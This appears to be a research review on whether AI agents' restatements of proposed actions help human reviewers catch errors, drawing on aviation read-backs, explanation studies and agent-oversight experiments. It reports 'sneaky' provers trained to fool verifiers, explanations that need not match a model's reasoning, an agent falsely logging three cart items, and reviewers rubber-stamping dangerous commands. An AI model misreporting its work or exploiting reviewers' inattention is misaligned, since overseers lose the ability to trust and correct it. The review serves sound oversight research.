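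In the deletion example, "I will remove the test accounts" would be a perfect read-back of the company's request, but only a paraphrase that gives the search rule could expose the Testa problem. That paraphrase would be harder to check, because the company couldn't just compare it with its own words.

Paraphrasing is risky when exact values matter. Some pilots in the 2009 study read back the frequency ending "one niner point zero" as "nineteen nothing" or "nineteen zip", which a pilot with limited English might not follow. A nurse who repeats "15 milligrams" as "a small dose" shows some understanding but leaves out the exact dose. For the same reason, the details of the account deletion should stay verbatim, with the explanation beside them.

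### Back-briefs and commander's intent

Soldiers often receive a goal and have to work out the plan themselves. US Army doctrine has separate checks for their understanding of the goal and for their plan. Right after receiving an order, subordinates give a *confirmation brief*, in which they tell the commander how they understand their tasks and the purpose behind them. In a *back-brief*, they explain how they intend to carry out the mission. The commander can then object if the plan is based on a misunderstanding or is a bad way to reach the right goal.

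Orders include a statement of the commander's intent so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan stops fitting the situation. In research published in 2000, Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods tested how well this works. Battalion commanders wrote orders for their company commanders. The researchers then told the company commanders about developments that the orders didn't cover and asked what they would do. Their decisions matched what the battalion commander wanted in only 34% of cases.

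The sample was small, with 16 company commanders from four battalions, and a mismatch doesn't prove that the subordinate's decision was bad. But these officers had trained together and had the orders in writing, so poor transmission is an unlikely explanation. They could presumably have repeated the orders accurately and still disagreed about what to do next. The study measured how well they understood the intent but didn't measure how much a back-brief would have helped.

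It also suggests a better question for a back-brief, such as "What will you do if the bridge is already down?" A subordinate who only describes the expected course of events may never reach the point where the two officers disagree, and this question is more likely to reveal the disagreement. For the account deletion, the equivalent might be "What will you do if one of these accounts has a paid subscription?"

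### When there is no original to compare with

The controller chooses the altitude that a pilot reads back, so every detail of the read-back can be compared with the original instruction, and any difference may be an error. An agent that proposes to delete accounts has chosen many of the details itself, and the company gave no instruction to compare them with.

| Detail in the restatement | Who chose it | What the reviewer can compare it with |
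|---|---|---|
| Accounts made in 2025 | The company | The original request |
| "Test" in the name | The agent | A list of the accounts that engineers made |
| Erase, not switch off | The agent | The company's rules on keeping data |
| 412 accounts | The search | The number of accounts the engineers remember making |

Only the first row resembles an aviation read-back. For the others, the reviewer needs knowledge from outside the conversation and may have to look for it. Premise 4 is therefore much harder to satisfy when the person restating the action also devised it. Controllers on the 1990s tapes missed between 11% and 40% of wrong read-backs, even though they knew the original instruction. A reviewer without an original probably would not do better, even with more time and a written text.

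The user could give more detail in advance. If the request included "about 400 accounts, all on the engineering team's list, and no customers", the reviewer could compare the agent's plan with each condition. Software could check the list directly. This takes more effort than typing "remove the test accounts", and the user has to think of the right conditions.

A restatement can also show which details came from the request and which the agent added. For example, an agent might write, "You asked me to remove the test accounts from 2025. I chose to find them by looking for 'test' in the name." The second sentence shows the reviewer a decision that nobody has checked. In a read-back, the listener checks for departures from the instruction, but this instruction didn't say how to find the accounts, so the reviewer has to ask whether the search rule was a good choice.

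Premise 5, that the restatement matches the action, can also be false in aviation. On one of the approach control tapes, a pilot read back the right frequency, dialled the wrong one and had to call the controller again.

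## How the length and clarity of AI explanations affect people who check them

An air traffic controller can catch a pilot reading back the wrong altitude because the controller knows the right one. People who ask a language model a question usually don't know the answer, so they have to judge the model's response partly by its explanation. People who review an AI agent's actions are often in the same position. Studies of such explanations therefore test the second half of premise 3, that clearer text lets a reader see mismatches, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasons.

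### More words, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions or to trivia questions. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' certainty varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

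In one experiment, people read whatever explanation the model gave by default. In another, the researchers had the models write nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. One question asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer is A, velocity. In these versions, GPT-3.5 sounds sure of it:

| Version | Typical length | What it contains |
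|---|---|---|
| Long | 115 words | The carts stick together, so they share a final velocity, and their different masses rule out other options |
| Short | 34 words | "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions" |
| Certainty only | 9 words | "I am sure that the answer is [A]" |

The short version gives a false reason for a correct answer, because a collision conserves total momentum, not velocity. Participants judged only the answer, so anyone who spotted the mistake might have done worse by rejecting a correct answer.

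People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the stated certainty. To test whether the extra confidence was deserved, Steyvers and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

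If the ratings follow the two bell curves of signal detection theory, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so the d′ values are 0.14 and 0.25. At either value, a reviewer who stopped 4 of 10 flawed actions would also stop about 30 of 90 sound ones.

These scores are partly a result of the study's design. The researchers varied the stated certainty regardless of whether the model was right, so "I am sure" didn't help people judge an answer. With the default explanations, people scored 0.59 to 0.60, which is still low compared with the scores of about 0.75 to 0.78 for the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers. Those probabilities contained useful information that was missing from the explanations.

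People's confidence in GPT-3.5's answers differed from the answers' actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the model's stated certainty matched its internal probability, and found that both calibration and discrimination were better. So a reviewer might gain more from "I am not sure that this rule finds only trial accounts" than from another paragraph of reasons, if the model's stated doubt tracks its real chance of error.

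Judging the model's answers better didn't help people answer better themselves. When they overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. This matters less for a reviewer, who can stop a doubtful deletion without knowing the correct search rule.

The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are now old. Current models get far more questions of this kind right, so confidence in their explanations is more often justified. The remaining errors may be harder to notice.

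### Contradictions in text from a newer model

A small experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to repeating the test with text from a more recent model, GPT-5. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with an answer of 42 to 150 words. In seven of the answers, they had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning.

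One problem is to decide whether a statement about free speech depends on a certain assumption about history. The reasoning in the model's answer supports "no." A flawed version of the answer would give the same reasoning but conclude "yes." Readers could catch this error without outside knowledge, just by comparing the last line with the lines before it.

These are the estimated rates at which people rejected answers, with d′ worked out from them:

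| Length of answer | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54.2% | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| Long | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.3 |

People did no better than guessing with short answers. They appeared to do much better with medium-length answers, but the evidence is weak. Friedman and colleagues grouped the answers by length afterwards, and each of the three groups had only two or three of the seven flawed answers. The groups also covered different problems, so one or two easy problems in the middle group could produce the whole pattern.

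People missed many contradictions at every explanation length, which is the more telling result. The equivalent in an agent's plan would be a sound search rule followed by a command that does something else, which is faulty execution. Evidently, a reviewer who sees the two side by side won't always compare them.

People can do worse than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw neither an explanation nor sources agreed with 78% of a model's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones, and were more confident when the model was wrong. The researchers attribute this to having deliberately picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. The Testa problem may be similar, because a rule that searches for "test" seems right to the agent and the reviewer for the same reason.

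### Reading and listening

Whether more text helps can also depend on whether people read or hear it. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, using a question-answering system that predates today's chatbots. Participants accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Each version of the experiment had 75 participants.

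| Explanation | Correct decisions, reading | Correct decisions, listening |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not tested | 57.2% |
| Answer and the system's confidence | not tested | 68.1% |
| One sentence from Wikipedia | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| A whole paragraph from Wikipedia | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| A dense summary, as long as the sentence | not tested | 71.3% |

The paragraph significantly hurt listeners. It seemed to help readers, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers can skip ahead or go back, while listeners have to keep up with 30 to 40 seconds of speech.

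The dense summary and the single sentence each took about 15 seconds to hear, but the summary contained more facts. It did not do measurably better than the confidence figure alone. Shortening a text may therefore not make it easier to check if each remaining word has to convey more information.

Many of the errors occurred because words in the evidence seemed to match the answer. For example, the system answered 30 when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League. Its evidence was a sentence about 30 teams playing in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. Many people accepted the answer even though the evidence included the correct number. The sentence already used simple words, so simpler vocabulary wouldn't have helped.

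At least 80% of participants found each kind of explanation helpful, and so did half of those who got only the answer. Asking reviewers whether they like a restatement is therefore a poor way to find out whether it works.

### When the explanation is wrong

The evidence in that experiment came from Wikipedia, but a chatbot writes its own explanation and can make a wrong answer sound well supported. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw the claim with a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages.

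The average accuracy was 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages, and reading the explanation took less than half as long. Splitting the claims by whether ChatGPT was right reveals a large difference:

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |

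In the last column, calculated from the other two, a wrong verdict by ChatGPT counts as a flaw and disagreement with it counts as an objection, although the first two groups never saw ChatGPT's verdict. By this measure, the explanation improved people's judgement, but it also made them much more likely to agree with ChatGPT, so they caught fewer of its errors than people who had read nothing.

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. The more often a model is right, the more helpful its explanations will seem if judged by readers' average accuracy, even if readers still miss two thirds of its errors.

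Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue for and against each claim. People who saw both arguments relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages.

The passages are like the list of 412 accounts, and the explanation is like the restatement. People seem to value the evidence when they can get at it easily. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could always open two documents with one click. They rated the documents the most useful source whether or not they also had an explanation, and whether the system was right or wrong.

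But people who got a written explanation used the documents less, and those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people clicked on links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. If reviewers have to open another window to see the 412 names, few may do so once they have read a fluent restatement.

### Predicting what a model will do

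A reviewer may also want to know what the agent would do in a case the restatement doesn't mention, such as an account called Testa. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studied a similar skill. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. After "Do all birds fly?", for example, the follow-up might be "Do some birds fly?" The volunteers predicted once without GPT-4's explanation and once with it.

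The volunteers' mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after they saw the explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Because they always saw the explanation second, some of the added confidence may come from having a second look.

Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, when the follow-up question supplied extra facts. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the first question, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

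Language models given the volunteers' task improved far more with the explanations, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models seem to have been allowed to decline to guess, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a company that tested its restatements only on other models could badly overestimate how much the restatements help people.

The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped them predict GPT-4's answer when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. They predicted badly when the explanation contained a plausible detail that didn't determine the answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly predicted from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

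For the account deletion, "whose name has 'test' in it" is such a criterion, and "our engineers no longer need them" is such a detail.

### Training a model to be easy to check

In the studies so far, researchers chose the form of the explanation. A model can also learn what form to use from whether a weaker reader can check its explanation. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model this way at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems. In the paper, *legibility* means being clear and easy to check.

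Their method has two players. The *prover* is a large model that writes solutions, and the *verifier* is a much smaller one that scores how convincing they are. Training goes like this:

1. The researchers divide the problems, whose answers they know, between the two players.
2. They train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. They train the prover, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover should write solutions that are correct and convincing, and a sneaky one should write solutions that are wrong and convincing.
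4. They start again with fresh copies of both models. The new verifier also trains on solutions by earlier provers, including the tricks that fooled the previous verifier.

For each problem, the prover makes several attempts, and its reward depends on how the verifier's score compares with the average for those attempts:

| Verifier's score | Answer fits the prover's role | Answer doesn't fit the role |
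|---|---|---|
| Above average | Plus the amount above average | Minus the amount above average |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a helpful prover makes three attempts, and the verifier scores them 2, 1 and 0. Only the first attempt scores above the average of 1, so it gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The other two get −1 either way. A correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier therefore gets the same penalty as a wrong one, which pushes the prover towards solutions that a weak reader can follow.

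Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts every one, which Kirchner and colleagues call *completeness*. The verifier should also reject every wrong solution from any sneaky prover of the same kind, which they call *soundness*. In signal detection terms, with a wrong solution as the signal, completeness means no false alarms and soundness means no misses.

To test whether this helped people, the researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Before the researchers trained the prover, the contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, it became very good at maths, but the contractors became slower and less accurate. The prover's solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

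Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately with each round of the game, and they needed less time. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. So the game seems to have preserved legibility while the model improved, but there is little sign that it made the solutions clearer than those of the starting model, which had already learned from solutions written by people.

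The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, but later ones might contain a single error, such as turning one phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. The contractors caught fewer of these over the rounds, although this was a pilot study with design flaws. In another pilot with the same flaws, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly.

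The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. A simulated reviewer would probably also need to know neither too little nor too much.

### The legibility tax and the translator

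The helpful prover trained in the game solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at 20 percentage points, from 80% of problems solved to about 60%.

Kirchner's group suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the finished solution for the reader. They added that training a model's working notes to look good could also teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee built the rewriting model, called a *translator*. It plays the same game against a verifier, except that the faithful version must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong.

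| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy. The ordinary game did much worse here than in the original study, perhaps because the model couldn't reason before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They used small, old models and didn't test the translations on people. Translation generally made the solutions shorter and more structured, but nobody has measured whether that made errors easier to find.

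A translator rewrites a solver's finished work so that someone else can check it, which is nearly the same as restating an action. This suggests that an agent could plan in whatever terms work best and still give the reviewer a plain version. But although 99.8% of translations were faithful, Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the steps are completely different.

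A restatement could give the right number of accounts and the right command but include a plausible, made-up reason for choosing them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. The faulty search rule is part of the reasoning, so an invented reason would make premise 5 false exactly where the reviewer needs it to be true.

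### How much a weaker model can use

Another way to measure legibility is to give a weaker model part of a solution and see whether it can complete it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* with 84,396 reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer. The traces came from 12 openly available models and covered competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

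The researchers cut each usable trace at many points and gave a small model everything before the cut. The score is the small model's average accuracy over all the cuts. For example, if it got 20% of answers right after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 80% after three quarters and 100% at the end, the score from those four cuts would be 62.5%. Traces score well when they lay out each step early and clearly.

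The most accurate models often did badly:

| Model | Own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B may leave out steps that it doesn't need but a weaker reader does. Longer traces generally helped more, though the ranking stayed broadly similar after the researchers allowed for length. The effect of length looks like the opposite of what Steyvers's group found with people, but the small models had to use the text to reach an answer, whereas the people had to judge an answer they already had.

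Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether whole traces were correct. In some traces, a larger model had planted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end. The result depended on the subject:

- In maths, the models whose traces helped weaker readers also produced traces that were easier to check. The weak checker caught more of the errors, and more of its objections were justified.
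- In the logic puzzles, more of the checker's objections were justified, but it didn't catch more errors.
- In science, the advantage disappeared after the researchers allowed for length.

People can check most maths steps using only what is on the page, but a science answer may depend on a fact they don't know, and they won't learn that fact from a different arrangement of the steps.

These are correlations across only 12 models, and all the readers were models. They don't show that rewriting a trace to score higher would make its errors easier to find, or that a person would benefit.

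### Simple words remain untested

None of these experiments gave people the same AI explanation in both plain and technical words. Steyvers's group told the models to use as few words as possible, which also removes reasons. González's group kept the summary as short as the sentence but put more facts into it. Warren's group matched the explanations for length but changed what they explained. Kirchner's provers could use any words that earned a high score. Cruz and Lombrozo swapped jargon for plain words, but their readers rated explanations rather than checking an AI system's work.

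The translator would make a direct test possible. Researchers could train two translators on the same solver, reward only one for keeping to a list of common words, and give people 45 seconds to judge right and wrong solutions from each. Grade-school maths already uses mostly everyday language, so the test would need a subject with more jargon, such as database management. Both translators would also have to keep the same details.

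The evidence on length is better, and it gives little reason to make restatements as short as possible. Shortening the 64-word deletion notice to "I will remove the test accounts" might well reduce some of readers' misplaced confidence, but it would also omit the rule that exposes the Testa problem.

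## Checking an AI agent's proposed action from a short description

An agent has to write a database command to delete accounts, and software can translate that command into English before it runs. A reviewer who can't read code could then check what the command would do instead of relying on the agent's account of its plan. Researchers have built such translators for spreadsheets and databases, and a few have measured whether they help people catch more errors.

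### Translating code back into English

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a spreadsheet tool in which a user types a request and a language model writes Python code for it. The tool then translates the code back into numbered steps in English, which the user can edit and resubmit. The steps must also work as a command that produces the same action. Liu and colleagues call this approach *grounded abstraction matching*.

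One participant asked how many Super Bowls (the finals of American football) the city of New Orleans had won. The code counted the games New Orleans had *hosted*. The participant couldn't see the code, and the number alone would have given little hint of the mistake, but the first step read "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans". The participant changed it to select the games won by the New Orleans Saints.

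This is what a restatement should do, but the study can't show how often it happens. All 24 participants solved every task, whether they had the translation or only advice on phrasing requests, so there were no final errors for the translation to prevent. People with the translation took about 33 minutes and the others 28, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with the translation seemed to understand better what the system could do, and they felt more in control of it.

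Studies of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, come closer to counting errors. *SQLucid* (2024) describes a tool that explains each step of a query in English, shows the data that each step produces, and lets users change the query by editing the explanation. Thirty people used it and two rival tools, with ten minutes and eight tasks for each:

| Tool | First query correct | Completed queries correct | Confidence (1 to 7) |
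|---|---|---|---|
| MISP, which asks the user questions | 51% | 56% | 3.79 |
| DIY, which explains steps and offers corrections in menus | 48% | 67% | 5.29 |
| SQLucid | 48% | 85% | 6.42 |

Confidence and accuracy rose together here, but the tools also differ in how easily a user can repair a query, so the figures don't show that people noticed more errors. In a follow-up with eight people, every version included the text explanation, and 81.6% of completed queries were correct with the explanation alone, compared with 84.3% with every feature turned on. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported good results with 24 people, also using explanations that users can edit.

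*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compares repairing wrong SQL queries with and without explanations. Its 26 participants succeeded 56% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 55% of the time by editing the query directly. Half of them ranked the explanations as the most useful of four methods, and nobody ranked them last. Since every query was wrong, the study provides little evidence about whether explanations help people tell correct queries from wrong ones. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the researchers counted a task as unaided whenever someone ignored the tool they had.

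A correct translation can also hide a mistake that depends on the data. One of SQLucid's developers tried 100 tasks and failed five because of misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stores the word "France". "Find people whose citizenship is French" sounds right, and a reader would have to look at the data to find the problem. Similarly, "accounts with 'test' in their names" sounds right, but it also matches the customer called Testa.

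In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an *assertion*, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right. A language model wrote the assertions, half of which were wrong. Most assertions came with an English comment describing what they checked.

The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They were about equally confident in both cases. Comments did not help overall. Programmers were less accurate with inaccurate comments than with exact ones, and more confident with inaccurate comments than with none (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5).

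An ambiguous English description can hide a bug. For example, one assertion is for a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, so it ignores two 3s, which are zero apart. If a comment said that "two different numbers in the list must be closer than the limit", "different" could mean separate entries or unequal values. A reader who takes it to mean separate entries will think the assertion is correct.

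*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who already know SQL and found that a language model made them faster but not more accurate. It recommends keeping the generated query where a reader can check it. Keeping the exact command alongside a restatement seems sensible too, since the command resolves ambiguities that the English leaves open.

### Faithful descriptions that people still misjudge

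In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) ensured that premise 5 held by manually checking each English description against the code and correcting it where necessary. Ten marketing and sales professionals then read eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales and listed the flaws they found.

The reviewers had good reason to check carefully, because a highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. All of them also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it, which premise 2 suggests should help.

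They still missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge. For example, the AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. On another task, the AI considered only advertising levels the company had already tried, and nobody objected. No group skipped the restating, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough.

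Virk and Liu then split each description into steps with headings and tested 18 new participants. This time, 8 of 9 people noticed the single price. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only 4 of 9 did, perhaps because the extra technical detail drew attention away from an obvious fault. The headings did not substantially change how many people noticed any other individual flaw.

In the first survey, participants flagged faulty logic more often than missing steps. The Testa problem can look like faulty logic or a missing step. "I search for names with 'test' in them" contains the weak rule, but fixing the problem requires a missing step, such as comparing the names with the engineers' own list. A reviewer who reads only the steps the agent took may never think of adding one.

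### The cart with two items in it

Agents that work in a web browser leave a longer record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that visits websites, clicks buttons and fills in forms. Magentic-UI shows users a *trace*, which is a record of its steps, reasons and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

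In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in as it worked. They and the agent got the following results:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List a website's tuna appetisers | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

The one wrong pizza order included garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The false statement was short and simple, and clearer wording would not have exposed the error. The participant could have found it only by checking the cart.

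The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also usually assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

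Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries for a second study:

- A *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A *citation* summary justifies the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- A *specification* lists the requirements that the answer must meet, with a tick for each one met, and the assumptions that the agent made.

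People saw a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could open the full trace whenever they liked.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s | 0.9 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s | 0.9 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s | 2.1 |

The counts and d′ values come from the published percentages, with the usual correction for small numbers. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The specification looks much better, but each design had its own three tasks, so easier tasks could explain the difference. The specification also took people over two minutes longer.

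Many participants who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one. Participants caught the smallest share of errors with the flowchart, which shows the process most prominently. Restating the account deletion as a list of steps (find the accounts from 2025, search for "test", count them, erase them) would encourage reviewers to accept it for the same reason.

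A specification for the deletion might include these lines:

| Type | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Every account dates from 2025 | Met |
| Requirement | Our engineers made every account | Unknown |
| Assumption | A name with "test" in it belongs to a trial account | Not checked |

With the last two lines, the reviewer would know where to look. But an agent can write them only if it has already noticed the weak point, so they wouldn't help in the hard cases, where the agent has missed it.

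### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages in the trace. Twelve new people judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

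| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. With the new interface, people who caught an error were faster (g = −0.65), people who missed an error were more confident (g = 0.85), and overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18).

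The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and averages. People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer rejections of correct answers. With the new interface, people were slightly more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one. If that holds up, a reviewer's confidence would not help decide which approvals to recheck.

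All these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% intervals are −1.54 to 0.12 for time, −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, and 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence, so the interface could have made people slower, or much more accurate.

The interface's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but followed the agent's trace, so when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. An automatic version would probably have the same problem unless it checked the requirements against something other than the trace.

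Both tests of summary designs used finished tasks, so participants had a result to inspect. In the third study, many participants redid the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Someone deciding whether to approve a deletion has no result to inspect. They might be more careful because the accounts are at stake, or less careful because the prompt interrupts other work.

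### Plans that sound plausible

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people who saw an AI agent's plan before the agent acted. They worked with the agent, which was based on GPT-3.5, on six simulated everyday tasks, and three of the plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out.

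The table shows how many of the 127 people who *couldn't* edit the plans trusted them to give a correct outcome. The last column shows how often the plans gave a correct outcome when nobody intervened.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
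| Set and change alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

These people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their d′ was roughly zero. This result is less bad than it sounds because the researchers defined flaws strictly. The credit card plan counted as flawed but usually worked, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The currency plan is a clearer example of misplaced trust. Most people expected it to work, but it put two transactions into a single step and the agent carried out only one.

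The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Restating the plan could not have revealed this mistake, because the agent made it later. When people could check each action, the share of correct outcomes rose from 6% to 23%, so they caught some of the bad choices but missed most of them.

Editing the plans didn't help on average. It improved the currency plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.35 on a five-point quality scale, but people also damaged plans that had been perfect. The alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Taking part in planning and execution also took more mental effort. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, whose plans contain fewer errors, but there is no obvious reason the remaining errors would look less plausible.

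### Approving without reading

People who use agents for hours a day get many more prompts than He's participants did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 97% figure alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command (approving it did no harm). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more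 prompts.

People in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, but they had nothing else to do and read plain descriptions instead of commands. Wording might account for part of the gap, but it can't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the testers saw the same kind of prompt throughout. No restatement will help someone who clicks "approve" without reading it. Air traffic controllers miss some wrong read-backs even though listening for errors is part of their job.

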